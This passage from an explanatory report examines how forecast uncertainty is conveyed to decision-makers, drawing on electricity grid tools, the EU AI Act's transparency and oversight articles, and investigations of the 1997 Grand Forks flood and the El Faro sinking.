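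The person who reads the forecast may also not be the one who acts on it. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, looked at software for optimising grid layouts and found it partly developed and in use at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. In most cases, a support team runs the simulations and advises the control room. An uncertainty band on the team's screen helps the operator only if the team passes the information on. The team could pass on the part that affects the decision by saying "switch at 17:00 unless the 16:00 forecast is below 90%" instead of just "switch at 17:00".

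NESO puts the savings from basic versions of these tools at up to $100 million, but says wider adoption remains a major challenge. The figure covers the tools as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the value of showing uncertainty.

Operators' limited attention is another barrier. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* describes operators who face more frequent congestion and narrower safety margins while they gather information from several separate systems. A probability on another screen adds to that load unless it replaces something. The hospital planners had a related problem, since they had no rule for acting on a wide band. A control room could address both problems by replacing an existing alarm with a probability shown beside the threshold for a particular remedy.

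### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components in the management of road traffic and in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. It is less clear whether a tool that only suggests plans to an operator counts as a safety component. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say the GridOptions team is following the Act as it develops, and that the first step is a comprehensive assessment of risks and legal requirements.

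Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must state its expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure that accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough to prevent that bias, since some participants in the drone experiment disregarded a reliability indicator.

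These high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as those in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Neither article prescribes a form of display, so a provider may use a band, a dotplot, a probability or a sentence. Article 13 puts the accuracy figures in the instructions, which an operator may never open during a shift. It also doesn't require separate figures for each lead time, although lead time is arguably one of the circumstances that affect accuracy. For the power line, a manual could truthfully give a typical error of 4.2 percentage points across the whole six-hour horizon. An operator who applied that figure to the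 forecast of 94% for six hours ahead would estimate the chance of an overload at 8% instead of 16%, and would wait even though the actual chance was above the 10% threshold for rerouting.

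## Case reports in which a forecast was taken as more exact than it was

A manual that gives one average error for a whole forecast horizon is a mild case of **misleading precision**, in which a display implies a more exact forecast than the model's record supports. Investigators described more serious cases after the 1997 flood at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the 2015 loss of the cargo ship *El Faro*. Both involved conventional forecasts from physical models and human forecasters, not AI. The people who relied on them were city officials, residents and a ship's captain, not control-room operators.

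### Grand Forks, 1997

On 27 February 1997, the US National Weather Service published an outlook for the spring crest of the Red River at East Grand Forks, opposite Grand Forks. According to the agency's timeline, the outlook was 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet if a normal amount fell. The record, from 1979, was 48.8 feet. In late March, the US Army Corps of Engineers recommended dikes 52 feet high, three feet above the higher figure.

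The river crested at 54.35 feet. Levees on both sides failed at river levels between 51.6 and 53 feet, and the National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* puts the damage in and around the two cities at $3.6 billion. Nobody died as a direct result of the flood.

Local officials had read the outlook in several ways, according to May 1997 interviews that *El Niño Policy Issues* (Oceanography in the 21st Century) quotes from an analysis by Roger Pielke. Some took the two figures as the lowest and highest possible crests. Others took 49 feet as a maximum or as an exact prediction. Those who allowed for error used margins ranging from one foot to six. The outlook gave no probabilities, so the officials had no way to tell which reading was right.

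They could have learned something from past outlooks. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* lists them for East Grand Forks, in feet:

| Year | No more rain or snow | Normal rain and snow | Crest | Crest minus higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 20.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 0.0 |
| 1982 | 32.0 | 42.0 | 37.1 | −4.9 |
| 1984 | 25.0 | 36.0 | 38.2 | +2.2 |
| 1985 | 28.0 | 35.0 | 25.8 | −9.2 |
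| 1986 | 32.0 | 39.0 | 37.9 | −1.1 |
| 1987 | 32.0 | 34.0 | 33.1 | −0.9 |
| 1989 | 31.0 | 40.0 | 44.3 | +4.3 |
| 1993 | 27.0 | 37.5 | 35.6 | −1.9 |
| 1994 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 33.0 | −9.0 |
| 1995 | 35.0 | 37.0 | 37.8 | +0.8 |
| 1996 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 45.8 | +1.3 |
| 1997 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 54.3 | +5.3 |

Before 1997, the crest fell between the two figures in only five years out of 11, so anyone who read them as a range was using an interval with about 45% coverage. The higher figure was closer to a median than a maximum. The largest earlier underestimate was 4.3 feet, in 1989. Adding that to the 1997 outlook gives 53.3 feet, which is above the recommended dikes.

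If the 1997 error was equally likely to take any rank among the 12, the chance of a crest above 53.3 feet was one in 12, or about 8%. At that chance, the cost-loss rule would have justified spending up to $300 million on protection certain to prevent a $3.6 billion loss. This figure is rough because nobody knew the loss in advance and higher dikes might not have held.

The true chance may also have been higher, because the outlook was for a flood larger than any on record. Forecasters predict the river's flow and convert it to a level with a rating curve, a graph fitted to past measurements. On 14 April they forecast a flow beyond the end of the curve, so the software extended the curve automatically. The forecasters' chart gave a visual cue of this but no explicit warning. They later raised the predicted level because they realised the curve was wrong, though they did not expect more water.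 An interval based on smaller floods would not have accounted for this source of error.

The outlook stayed at 49 feet through March, and the repetition made the figure look firmer than it was. On 3 April the river model gave a peak well below that, but forecasters were reluctant to lower the figure. A blizzard then brought more precipitation than normal, so they kept the 49 feet but dropped the condition attached to it. According to the National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, many users "developed a false sense of precision", although forecasters generally included qualifications. Some people also became complacent because the outlook was only 0.2 feet above the 1979 flood, which the city had survived.

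From 14 April, the forecast rose in small steps from 50 feet to 54 feet. It reached 54 feet on the evening of 18 April, after levees had begun to fail. Each step encouraged crews to add "just one more foot" until it was too late to move resources to critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods. The faulty rating curve caused all the rises, so an early rise made another more likely, unlike the revisions in the power-line example.

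The Corps had a draft rating curve from a flood-control study but had not sent it to the forecasters. It said afterwards that it had no reason until 17 April to think its curve was better. *Caveant admonitus ("Let the forewarned beware")*, a scholarly review, identifies breakdowns throughout the chain from data collection to action. Responsibility was also unclear, as *Who decides?* (Pielke, 1999) discusses. According to *Oceanography in the 21st Century*, Pielke's recommendations include letting local officials decide how much risk a community should take.

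With a probability in February, those officials would have had seven weeks to plan for a crest above 52 feet. The Corps did not order crews to prepare to raise the levees to 54 feet until 16 April, and the eventual crest was slightly higher than that. But officials might not have used a probability. When the assessment team asked what they wanted, some preferred a single best estimate, and others would accept a range only if it was narrow, such as two feet. The earlier errors imply a range of 39.8 to 53.3 feet.

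The National Weather Service (1998) recommended investigating explicit probabilities for the outlooks. By 2009, it was giving a 50% chance that the river at Fargo, upstream, would reach 38.6 feet, according to MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009). Daily river forecasts changed more slowly. *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management* (Hoss, 2013) describes them as single expected levels for the next four days, with errors of up to several feet, and reports that they tended to be too low, especially at longer lead times.

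### *El Faro*, 2015

*El Faro* left Jacksonville, Florida, for Puerto Rico on the evening of 29 September 2015 and sank near the Bahamas on 1 October, close to the centre of Hurricane Joaquin. All 33 people aboard died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recovered the ship's voyage recorder, so the NTSB's *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017) can compare what the crew said with the forecasts they had.

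The ship had two main sources of storm forecasts, both based on the National Hurricane Center's advisories. A satellite terminal on the bridge, called Sat-C, printed each advisory as text soon after its release, and the crew had to plot the coordinates by hand. The captain preferred the Bon Voyage System (BVS), a commercial program that drew the storm on a colour map with wind, pressure and wave heights. A solid red symbol marked the storm's centre, and users could move the map forward in three-hour steps.

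The storm data in a BVS file were usually about six hours old when the file arrived, but on the morning of 30 September a fault made them about 12 hours old. The files went only to the captain's email address. He didn't download the one sent at 23:02 that evening until 04:45 the next day, when its storm data were almost 12 hours old. More current updates were available on request, but no one on the ship had requested any.

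Three times that night, officers on the bridge called the captain with concerns about the route. The newest map he had downloaded and the newest text on the bridge gave different forecasts of the storm at 08:00, shortly after the ship sank:

| Source | Advisory issued, 30 September | Error in position (nautical miles) | Average error at that lead time | Error in wind speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
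| Captain's latest BVS map | about 11:00 | 62 | 45 | 30 knots too low |
| Latest Sat-C text | about 23:00 | 25 | 28 | 5 knots too low |

Some of the captain's error came from an unusually poor forecast, which was off by 62 miles, more than the average at that lead time. But the newer advisory, already on the bridge, was 37 miles closer to the truth. Even the best current forecast is uncertain, but a forecast's age is known, and the captain could have removed the error it caused by using the newer text.

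He seems to have confused the two. At 05:03, he compared the old map with a text that had arrived 16 minutes earlier and said, "We're getting conflicting reports as to where the center of the storm is". He likened this to having five satellite-navigation receivers that gave five positions. The NTSB concluded that he most likely did not realise that Sat-C was more current. Professional Mariner reported that a separate Coast Guard inquiry found the ship's officers were unaware of the delay in BVS.

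A prominent time of issue, or a warning that a newer advisory existed, could have prevented this mistake. An uncertainty band would not have corrected it and might even have hidden it, because the newer position could have fallen inside the band around the old one and looked like ordinary variation.

A display of forecast uncertainty could have helped with a different decision, the captain's plan on the morning of 30 September to pass 65 nautical miles south of the storm about a day later. The average position error for a 24-hour forecast was 45 miles. If errors are normally distributed and equally likely in every direction, the plan had about a one-in-three chance of taking the ship within 50 miles of the centre. Winds of 50 knots extended that far on one side of the storm the next morning. By 11:00 on 30 September, the Center's forecast cone included the place where the ship later sank,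 but the crew probably had no access to the graphic. The NTSB recommended making it available by email.

Even so, the captain knew the forecast was uncertain. He called the storm "very unpredictable" on the afternoon of 30 September, yet made only two small changes of course. During the night he declined a more southerly route that his officers suggested, although a month earlier he had taken a longer route to avoid another storm. The NTSB found that the ship was receiving enough weather information for his decisions. *El Faro's Captain, Owner Faulted by NTSB* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2017) reports that the NTSB attributed the loss to his failure to avoid the hurricane despite numerous opportunities, and named the operator's poor oversight and inadequate safety management as contributing causes.

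According to the NTSB's *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro*, the operator had not formally trained crews to use BVS, had not effectively trained officers to challenge a captain's decisions, and did not track the ship's position relative to the storm. A clearer map might have made the officers' warnings more persuasive, but the captain would still have had to come to the bridge to see it.

### Hindsight and selection bias

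People who know how an event ended tend to think it was easier to predict than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This can distort an analysis of the Grand Forks record. Adding the 1989 error of 4.3 feet to the 1997 outlook of 49 feet gives 53.3 feet. But that error was also 10.75% of the 1989 outlook, and raising the 1997 outlook by the same percentage gives 54.3 feet, the crest in the table. An analyst who knows the answer could choose the percentage method and claim that the flood was almost exactly predictable from the record. In February 1997, nobody had a good reason to choose that method, or to expect a repeat of 1989 instead of 1994, when the river stayed nine feet below the outlook.

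The *El Faro* investigators avoided this bias in at least one judgement. Weener (2018), testifying for the NTSB, said the captain's decision to leave port was reasonable given his options for avoiding the storm, although the voyage ended in disaster. The night of 30 September is harder to judge fairly. The third mate calculated from the latest advisory that the ship would pass 22 miles from the storm's centre, and readers now know that this was about right, but the captain had seen two days of changing forecasts.

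Selection bias arises because investigators study disasters and rarely study uneventful days. Suppose people treat a forecast as exact in 900 of 1,000 decisions, and 1% of decisions end in disaster whether or not they do. Investigators would find that someone had treated the forecast as exact in nine of the ten disasters, even though this had no effect on the outcome. To detect an effect, researchers would also need to know how people read the forecasts in the other 990 cases.

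In 1997, Fargo received the same kind of outlook for the Red River, 37.5 feet, and the river crested two feet higher. Fargo's residents may have misread the figure just as often, but investigators had less reason to ask because the error was smaller. At East Grand Forks, the crest had been at or below the higher figure in seven of the 11 earlier years, so people who treated it as a maximum had usually been right.

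The evidence from the *El Faro* is also stronger, because the recording captured what people said before they knew the outcome. Most of the evidence about how people read the Grand Forks outlook comes from interviews after the flood, when officials and forecasters both had reason to defend themselves. The National Weather Service was also assessing its own forecasts. One source from before the flood is a local newspaper report of 8 April 1997 that experts were forecasting "a maximum 49-foot crest".

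Neither investigation measured how much the display contributed. The NTSB lists old weather information as one of 11 safety issues, alongside flooding, loss of propulsion and unsuitable lifeboats. Estimating its effect would require records of voyages on which captains used equally old weather files near a storm and arrived safely.
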